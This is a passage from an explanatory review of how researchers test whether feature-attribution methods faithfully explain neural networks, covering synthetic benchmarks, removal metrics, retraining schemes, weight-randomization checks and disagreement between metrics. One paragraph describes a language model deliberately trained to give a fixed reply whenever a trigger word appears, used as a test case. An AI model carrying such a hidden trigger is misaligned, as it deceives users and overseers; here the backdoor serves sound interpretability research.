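- **Images.** They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species after they dropped those that differed only in colour. To remove a part, they set its pixels to black. The resulting change in the network's output became the score of every pixel in that part.
- **Time series.** They followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gave a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a wing, they erased it from the silhouette and traced the outline again, keeping the original centre.
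- **Tabular data.** Each case has three features, with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The reference score of a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature goes down by one step.

The main metric, similarity, scales the attributions and the reference so that each sums to 1, then adds up their overlap. Scores range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Method | Images | Time series | Tabular data |
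|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions of interest) | – | 0.386 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful and that different methods suit different kinds of data. The scores vary widely, but some of the variation comes from the design of the test.

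This is clearest for the tabular data, where the step is only 0.01. The output then changes by almost exactly the slope times 0.01. The similarity metric compares only shares, so the 0.01 cancels out and the reference is practically the gradient. The gradient method's score of 0.980 is therefore expected and confirms little more than that the calculation works.

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used a baseline of 0, so they estimated a different quantity. The label in the tabular data depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

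$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

If the model is the sum itself, with *x*₁ = 0.9 and the other two features at 0.5, a small change in *x*₁ has little effect because the first curve is nearly flat at 0.9. Yet *x*₁ accounts for most of the total.

| Share of importance | *x*₁ = 0.9 | *x*₂ = 0.5 | *x*₃ = 0.5 |
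|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one step down | 23.5% | 51.0% | 25.5% |
| Effect of setting the feature to 0 | 65.1% | 23.3% | 11.6% |

Both rows are correct, yet their similarity is only 0.58. A method that calculated the second row perfectly would score about the same as the four zero-baseline methods did in the study. This example uses only one input, and the real network outputs a probability instead of the sum. At other inputs, such as 0.5 for all three features, the two rows are almost the same. But the example shows that we cannot read the gap between 0.980 and 0.560 as a difference in quality. A fairer test would compare each method with a reference that uses the same baseline.

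The image scores do not have this problem, because the reference and most of the methods replaced pixels with black. The scores are low, but they are hard to summarize because they vary so much between images. Integrated Gradients had a mean of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is possible only if many images scored close to 0 and many others close to 1. The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. LIME had the lowest similarity but did best on the study's two other metrics. On one of these, which measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, LIME scored 0.932, while plain gradients scored 0.500, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into patches that tend to separate the bird from the background. LIME therefore finds the bird but does not identify which parts of it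 matter.

In this comparison, KernelSHAP sampled only 25 variants of each image, while LIME sampled 1,500. Twenty-five is plenty for the tabular data, where three features can be present or absent in only eight combinations, but an image with dozens of patches has billions of combinations. KernelSHAP's image score may therefore reflect the small number of samples as much as the method itself.

KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on time series also looks like an effect of the set-up. It treated each point as a separate feature, and removing one point out of a thousand barely changes the outline. T-SHAP, which also uses Shapley values but groups neighbouring points, scored 0.424 with windows. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and add that they used a small set of background data to keep the computation feasible.

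The time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63, compared with 0.89 for images and 0.98 for tabular data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reply that the reference describes what the model does, whether the model is right or wrong. This is a good defence of the reference scores, but it does not show that the methods would rank the same on a classifier good enough to use.

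### Attempts to remove false positives

A benchmark with known answers can also show whether a proposed remedy works. Gjølbye and colleagues used XAI-TRIS to test PatternLocal, their method for preventing explanations from assigning importance to suppressors. It clearly beat the other methods on the XOR task and on moving shapes, except that edge filters located the moving shapes as well or better when backgrounds were smoothed.

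In their most informative experiment, they kept the visibility of the shapes fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the XOR task. The other methods got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, while PatternLocal stayed stable. This is good evidence that correlated noise caused the errors and that PatternLocal addresses that cause.

The comparison somewhat favored PatternLocal, however. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the reference answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, while plain gradients had none. A user with real data has no reference answers for tuning, so PatternLocal's advantage may be smaller in practice.

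In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried to clean the data instead by whitening it, which removes the correlations between features before training. Suppressors work through correlations, so whitening might remove the problem. The researchers applied five whitening techniques to a smaller version of XAI-TRIS and tested 16 attribution methods on models trained with the transformed images.

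On average, three of the techniques raised the scores on smoothed backgrounds nearly to those on independent noise, but the gains varied greatly between attribution methods and between models. The other two techniques helped less. One of them, partial regression, predicts each feature from all the others and keeps only the part they don't predict.

With only two features, the result was the opposite. The researchers derived the best possible linear model after each transformation and found that only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. In the server example, subtracting everything the path delay predicts from the total response time leaves only the processing time, so the model no longer needs the path probe. With many features, each prediction mixes signals from all the other features, so the subtraction no longer separates them cleanly.

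Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening gives no general protection against suppressors. It also requires training a new model on the whitened data, so it cannot correct the explanations of a model already in use.

### Do the results transfer to real models?

Real data are messier than the data in all these tests, so a method might find a T in noise but fail on a medical scan, or the reverse.

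Some evidence supports this objection. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions, where it lost the lead it had on most of the tetromino tasks. Its average earth mover's distance (lower is better here) was 0.166, compared with 0.101 for Integrated Gradients. When the researchers counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, the order reversed, with 0.102 for PatternLocal and 0.166 for Integrated Gradients. They argue that the second comparison is more realistic because users look mainly at the strongest regions. They may be right, but even with that threshold, Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of its importance on the lesions on average, although this share varied widely from scan to scan. The paper's claim that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" across both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

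Scores can change even between two versions of one model. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Occlusion, one of the five methods they tried, scored 1.000 on a version tuned heavily to respond to the word and 0.078 on a version that kept more of its general abilities. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions.

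The usual reply is that a failure is more informative than a success. If a method cannot find the important features in a case simple enough to check, its users need some reason to believe it will do better on a case they cannot check. Hesse and colleagues argue similarly that their birds remain a valuable test as long as methods still do poorly on them. They compare the birds to a laboratory experiment, which is useful because it leaves out irrelevant influences. They also tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, and the results hardly changed.

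One of their findings concerns ProtoPNet, a network that justifies its output by pointing to patches of training images that supposedly look similar. Of 1,000 patches from the test birds, only 510 shared a body part with the training patch they were meant to resemble. An earlier study with human participants reached a similar conclusion about the method.

Failures on hand-set networks don't always carry over to trained networks either. In the conflict test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set networks but only 0.060 on networks trained on the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the slopes are rarely all zero at once. The weakness is real, but it matters less often than the hand-set networks suggested. Clark and colleagues also mention that a strict synthetic benchmark could lead people to reject a method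 that is good enough for its actual purpose.

How much a failure counts therefore depends on what the method was supposed to calculate. DeepLIFT assigned importance to features that had no effect, which is an error under any definition, and one small test was enough to show it. The low scores of the zero-baseline methods on tabular data are much weaker evidence, because those methods were estimating a different quantity from the reference. Hesse and colleagues recommend further tests on natural images for methods that pass, although there is no reference answer for those images.

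## How can faithfulness be tested by changing the input or the model?

Natural photographs and real network traffic come without reference scores, but researchers can still test an attribution by changing the input or the model. If the attribution ranks one feature above another, removing the higher-ranked feature should usually change the output more. If it describes what a network has learned, it should also change when researchers scramble the network's weights.

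### Removing features and recording the output

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two removal metrics, deletion and insertion, along with the masking method that gave the paper its name. To calculate a deletion score, a program replaces features with the baseline, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the model after each replacement. The score is the area under the resulting curve. With *d* features, it is

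$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input with its *k* highest-ranked features at the baseline. A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early.

Take the model *f* = 0.6*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c*, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
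| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |

The first area is the average of the three midpoints 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. No other order gives a lower score.

Insertion works in the opposite direction, starting from the baseline and restoring the features in order of rank, so a high area is good. Restoring *a*, *b* and *c* in turn gives 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, with an area of 0.67.

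Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that did not depend on human annotations. Under such tests, if a network recognizes a car partly from the road beneath it, an explanation would get credit for highlighting the road.

Researchers who study text often test a short list of words, called a rationale, instead of a full ranking. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formulas for two common metrics:

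$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Here *s* is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, *x*\_{∖R} is the text without the rationale, and *x*\_R is the rationale alone. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability a lot, and *low* sufficiency, despite the name, because the probability falls little when the model sees only the rationale. In the three-feature model, the rationale {*a*} has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while {*c*} has 0.1 and 0.9.

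None of these metrics uses the sizes of the attributions, except to put the features in order. Infidelity does use them. A program subtracts a random perturbation *I* from the input, predicts the change in output from the attributions *φ*, and squares the error:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - (f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The term *φ*ᵀ*I* multiplies each attribution by the perturbation of its feature and adds up the results. Low infidelity is good. Faithfulness correlation makes a similar comparison but ignores scale. A program removes random sets of features *S* and correlates the total attribution of each set with the drop in output:

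$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

The next table shows three of the metrics applied to the same model. For the last two columns, the program removes one feature at a time and removes every feature equally often.

| Attributions for *a*, *b*, *c* | Deletion | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
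| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 12.42 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.97 | 0.17 |

Only infidelity penalizes the second row for being ten times too large, which is one simple way in which metrics come to disagree.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input?

The output may drop because the change removed information or merely because it made the input out-of-distribution, as with the grey square over a bird's beak.

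Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this second effect can be. In photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a network needs, and the standard network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

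The problem is smaller for some kinds of data. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) blanked 10% of each input. An image network's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81%, while one text classifier's fell only from 82.45% to 79.82%.

Removal can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they still filled the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring removes little information.

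### How the baseline changes the ranking

Petsiuk's group had practical reasons for both choices, but other researchers have chosen differently. *Back to the Baseline* scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a widely used image network, with 11 baselines that included black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. Under deletion, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable one.

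Which feature appears to matter more can depend on how the input is changed, even in a linear model. Suppose one feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting each to zero changes the output by 2 and 5, respectively, so the second feature appears to matter more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1 and 0.5, so the first appears to matter more. The rankings differ because setting a feature to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, while the effect of the added noise depends only on the weight.

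*Back to the Baseline* proves that on linear models with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and gradient × input (the slope multiplied by the feature's value) get the best deletion scores. When the test adds noise instead, the paper says the best scores come from plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This second result needs a correction, because noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when a weight is positive, so changing the features with the largest weights first gives the highest deletion score, not the lowest. The result holds if the score measures the size of the change in output instead of the drop. With either score, the best order for changing features depends on the baseline.

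Insertion rankings on the ResNet50 were much more stable, but this is probably an artifact of scoring images unlike the training data. The researchers measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts with an image that is all baseline, so it may mainly measure how quickly a method makes the image resemble the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, an earlier proposal for stabilizing the rankings, did not remove the dependence on the baseline either.

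*Back to the Baseline* requires a good baseline to remove information and keep the image close to the training distribution. Among the 11 baselines, those that removed more information also produced images further from that distribution. Most also failed to work as an empty input, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the baseline.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model does not solve this. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it and the snow is removed, the generative model may paint in more snow, so the evidence stays in the picture.

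The paper proposes a separate baseline for each network. An optimizer searches for an image that brings the activations entering the network's final layer as close to zero as possible. It keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of natural images and varies only how that detail is arranged. The resulting image contains almost nothing that the network recognizes, and it achieved a better trade-off than the standard baselines. It is therefore a reasonable candidate, but the experiments do not show that it ranks explanation methods more accurately. The optimizer may also miss the best image, and using a different baseline for each network makes scores harder to compare between networks.

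### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, changing the model so that altered images are no longer unfamiliar. Their procedure, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour. The researchers train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the attributions, the faster accuracy should fall as the share of removed pixels grows.

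By this measure, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image did far better. One squares the gradients, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. The original study created 540 altered datasets and repeated each training five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, for a total of 120 training runs, and used small images because ImageNet would have taken too long.

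More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the explanations. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a faithful attribution ranks that one first. But when that feature is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the other and remain accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone.

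The test on artificial data that Hooker's group used to support ROAR can also be interpreted another way. Each case had 16 features, four of them informative, and the group tested a ranking that put the 12 uninformative ones first. Removing features in that order without retraining made accuracy fall quickly, so the reversed ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to go, which the group took as proof that ROAR was right. However, in their formula all 16 features share a source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features as suppressors, to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model may therefore have depended on them, and the early drop would correctly reflect that. On this interpretation, ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not which features the model uses.

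In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another flaw: the shape of the removed area can give away the answer. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and the program paints over it. The new network only has to see which side is painted over, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

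The leak is large in practice. Rong's group trained networks on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution would remove. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the removed area hard to spot. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves for all of them together.

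With this filling, the rankings with and without retraining were so similar (a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first) that Rong's group dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The rankings also became more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first, with their correlation without retraining rising from 0.01 to 0.58. ROAD is still in use, for instance in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

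But ROAR and ROAD also give better scores to blurry attributions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps with a standard blur filter that used neither the model nor the image. The blurred maps scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, though some of the differences were small.

Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it can improve a noisy estimate, as averaging repeated measurements does, so better scores for blurred maps are not necessarily wrong. The result of a simpler experiment by Song and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They removed half of each bird photograph at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and retrained. Accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. No model was used to choose which pixels to remove, so the whole difference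 came from the shape of the removed area.

They also prove that an attribution can lose all its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, the input is two random bits and the label equals the first. If an attribution sometimes ranks the second bit higher because the model relies on it more, ROAR removes that bit and the first bit still reveals the label. A rule that ignores the model and always ranks the first bit higher removes the information about the label every time, so it scores better.

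### Training the model to expect gaps

Making gaps familiar takes less computation when researchers train one model on inputs with random parts missing, as Hesse and colleagues did with their incomplete birds. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies this to text by hiding random words from RoBERTa, a language model that already has a special symbol for a hidden word, during the final stage of training. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that texts with hidden words were no longer out-of-distribution.

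This training doesn't use explanations, so the masks can't leak the class, and the same model can be used to test every explanation method. If the developer deploys that model, the test also applies to the model in use. However, the developer has to plan for this training in advance. An auditor who receives a finished model can only train a modified copy, so the scores describe the copy rather than the original.

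In F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues accept this compromise and try to keep the copy close to the original. They fine-tune the copy (continue its training) with up to 10% of each input blanked at random. They then remove a random selection of the highest-ranked features, never more than the same 10% of the input, and average the loss of accuracy over 50 draws. By default, the program removes half of the top-ranked features or 10% of all features, whichever is smaller. In an image of 1,000 pixels, it would remove 50 of the top 100, but only 100 of the top 500.

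To check F-Fidelity, Zheng's group added increasing amounts of noise to one explanation, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. They then scored each metric's ranking on a scale from 1 (the correct order) to −1 (the exact reverse). The most difficult test in their main image experiments used Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network. When the important pixels were removed first, ordinary removal scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both tended to rate noisier explanations as better. F-Fidelity scored 0.60. With another explanation method on the same network, F-Fidelity scored 1, while the two older metrics scored between 0.6 and 0.7.

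This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, but weaker evidence that it can rank different methods, because two methods may differ in ways that do not resemble noise. The check also depends on the original explanation being good, since adding noise to a useless one doesn't make it worse.

The method requires one more round of training per model, plus 50 runs for each input. Its main flaw is again that the copy is a different model. At the 10% setting, the image network's accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed (73.10% instead of 73.23%), but the two networks could still use different features. When the researchers blanked more of the input during fine-tuning, the copy handled gaps better, but its predictions matched the original's less often. Zheng's group recommends the method mainly for models that are sensitive to missing inputs, and considers simpler metrics adequate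 for many text classifiers.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Another kind of test changes the model and keeps the input the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the explanations before and after. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so an explanation that stays the same without them cannot describe what it learned. In the linear model *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, the gradient explanation is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes when the weights change. For deep networks, the paper randomized all the weights at once, one layer after another until every layer was random, or a single layer at a time while keeping the others intact.

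Its best-known finding was that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines that method with Grad-CAM, gave explanations that did not depend on the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that both had done well on other metrics. A companion test compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels.

The weight test can detect methods that ignore the model, like the edge filters in Clark and colleagues' experiments, which draw the same outlines whatever the model does. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. For example, a faulty program that swapped the two weights and returned (*w*₂, *w*₁) would pass, because its output also changes with the weights.

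Later work showed that failing the test can also be misleading. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both lead to highlights on that object, because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead built images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed clearly from those for a random one. Its original failure was therefore partly a result of the images.

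How researchers scramble the weights also matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a gradient map could change because of the noise alone.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the network's weights in several orders. For the fourth layer, the correlation between the old and new explanations was 0.02 when layers were shuffled progressively from the top of the network, and 0.92 when only that layer was shuffled. The high correlation does not necessarily count against the method, because shuffling one layer may leave most of the network's behaviour intact.

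Researchers can get different results from the same scrambled network depending on how they compare the maps from before and after scrambling. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomization, which looks like a clear failure. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and their top 10% of image patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give, so the method appears to pass by these measures. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps with nearly uniform values, even if they rank the patches differently. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose values all change sign counts as unchanged.

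Two revisions are meant to make the test more reliable. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one that averages the results over slightly noisy copies of the input, which reduces the effect of random variation in a single map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes another that randomizes the whole network once and measures the relative increase in the explanation's complexity, instead of comparing two maps directly. This is faster than randomizing layer by layer, but an increase in complexity does not show that the original map marked the right features.

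Comparing random networks with one another can help to decide how much change is enough. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain forecasts for Hurricane Laura from a trained weather model and from copies with five different sets of random weights. The random copies' explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's. This held for 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and for the 50 with the largest errors. Because the random copies had learned nothing, the similarity between their explanations must come from the input, the network's structure or the explanation method.

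## When faithfulness metrics disagree, which should be believed?

Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature *a* or feature *b* is present, and 0 otherwise. On one input both are present, but the explanation names only *a*. Sufficiency measures how much the output drops when the model sees only the named features. The explanation scores 0, which is perfect, because *a* alone keeps the output at 1. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when the named features are removed. The explanation scores 0 again, but on this metric 0 is the worst possible score for this model. The output doesn't drop because *b* is still present.

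Neither calculation contains an error. The model is fully known, and each combination of *a* and *b* is an ordinary input for it, so the disagreement does not come from unfamiliar inputs either. The same explanation gets other pairs of scores on other models:

| Model outputs 1 if | Sufficiency of "*a*" (low is good) | Comprehensiveness of "*a*" (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* is present | 0 | 0 |
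| *a* and *b* are both present | 1 | 1 |
| *a* is present | 0 | 1 |
| *b* is present | 1 | 0 |

The "*a* or *b*" model gets the same comprehensiveness score as a model that ignores *a*, and the same sufficiency score as one that uses only *a*. Together, the two scores identify each of the four models, so their disagreement is informative here. Disagreement is harder to interpret in real networks, because it may also come from errors in the metrics.

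### The first tests of the metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed the concepts of validity and reliability from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking the validity of a faithfulness metric would require the true attributions, but researchers can check its reliability without them. A valid metric has to be reliable, though a reliable one may still be invalid, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also points out.

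Tomsett's group trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and applied four attribution methods, plus an edge detector that ignores the network. For two of the metrics, they removed pixels in order of rank, starting with the highest for one and the lowest for the other. The third metric was the correlation between pixels' attributions and the drop in output from removing each pixel alone. They replaced removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

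Changing the order in which pixels were removed reversed the ranking of the methods. SHAP and gradient × input did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best and gradient × input came last.

The researchers traced this to two causes. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Second, SHAP and gradient × input produce negative attributions, which did badly on images where the network was already very confident. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random instead of worse.

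They also measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods from one image to the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. However, one method may really be better on frogs and another on trucks, which makes the low agreement weaker evidence against the metrics. Low agreement is also not inevitable. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) evaluated explanations of a model's uncertainty with eight metrics, most of which ranked the methods consistently across samples.

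The weak agreement between metrics is more troubling. For SHAP, the scores from removing single pixels had a correlation of 0.00 with the scores from removing the highest-ranked pixels in sequence. For plain gradients, the correlation was 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the study that researchers should use several metrics and report where the metrics disagree.

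In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, software that scores a metric's reliability from 0 to 1. It adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, a good metric's scores should stay about the same. If the noise changes the predicted class, the scores should change clearly. MetaQuantus applies both tests to the scores and to the rankings or comparisons based on them, then averages the four results.

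None of the ten metrics tested reached a score of 1. On ImageNet, pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of rank, averaged 0.70, and faithfulness correlation averaged 0.48. Part of the score is the share of ranks that stay the same after weak noise is added. For faithfulness correlation, this share was 34% with noise in the input and 33% with noise in the weights. The experiment ranked three explanation methods, so two random rankings would match in a third of the positions on average. The metric's ranking on single images was therefore no more stable than chance, possibly because the metric draws random sets of features. Pixel flipping kept about 71% of its ranks.

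A high MetaQuantus score does not show much, however, because a metric could probably get one without measuring anything about explanations. For example, a metric could ignore the explanation and return the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Weak noise would hardly change this number, strong noise would usually lower it, and all explanation methods would tie every time. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers reliability and that nobody can establish validity without a ground truth.

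### Two large comparisons

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It begins with a table of 18 earlier studies, most of which had tested a handful of methods with a few metrics. The studies contradicted one another on some methods, including Grad-CAM. Klein's group recommended Expected Gradients as a first choice, a method none of the earlier studies had tested. It is related to Integrated Gradients but uses many baselines.

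LATEC covers photographs and other flat images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. It uses three datasets and three networks for each type of data. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave each explanation method were closer together than random ranks would be. For faithfulness on images, they were closer in 44% of cases on average, with Expected Gradients passing the test in every case and occlusion in none.

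Their ranking procedure is meant to keep such disagreement visible. For each metric, they take a method's median score on every combination of dataset and network, so a few extreme scores have little influence. They average each method's medians and use the averages to rank the methods under that metric, because raw scores from different metrics are on different scales. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

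The spread of a method's ranks matters because the average doesn't show how much the metrics disagree. On images, LIME had a mean faithfulness rank of 14.7 out of 17, and no metric placed it higher than 9th. Occlusion had a middling mean rank of 9.3, but individual metrics placed it anywhere from 2nd to 16th.

Klein and colleagues' claim that Expected Gradients consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness is too strong. On point clouds, its mean rank was 8.0 out of 14 methods, about the middle, while LIME had the best mean rank, 5.2.

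*DocXEval* reached a different conclusion about occlusion. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics, using eight datasets and four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Occlusion had the best average rank for faithfulness, and they judged it the most reliable method overall. Raw attention, which takes importance directly from the weights that a transformer uses to combine parts of its input, came next.

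Many differences between methods were not statistically significant, and two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, barely distinguished the methods. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes consistently in one direction as features are replaced, and 0 otherwise. It was nearly always 0, because even one small reversal rules out a 1. Infidelity was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues call both metrics unreliable for this setting.

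Five other faithfulness metrics correlated strongly, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in the model's output as the top-ranked features are removed. Saifullah and colleagues argue that this agreement can increase confidence in the results.

### Does agreement show that the metrics are valid?

All five metrics replace features with a baseline and record the model's output. If the baseline skews that output, it can distort all five scores in the same way, and the scores will still agree.

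Saifullah's group tried several baselines as replacements for words, positions and images, and kept those that reduced the models' performance least, reasoning that a larger drop is more likely to come from unfamiliar inputs. But a replacement that removes less information would also reduce performance less, so this procedure can't be used to distinguish a realistic baseline from a weak one.

Infidelity, by contrast, added noise to the input and used no baseline, so it may have disagreed with the other metrics only because it measured something else. The better reason to discard it is that it gave nearly every method the same score.

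Agreement between faithfulness metrics can be misleading. In LATEC, three of them produced identical rankings of all 17 methods on 3D volumes. Most of that ranking follows the order in which the paper lists the methods, including an unbroken run of six that contains LIME, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. The identical rankings seem more likely to come from tied or missing scores being sorted by list position than from three metrics independently reaching the same result.

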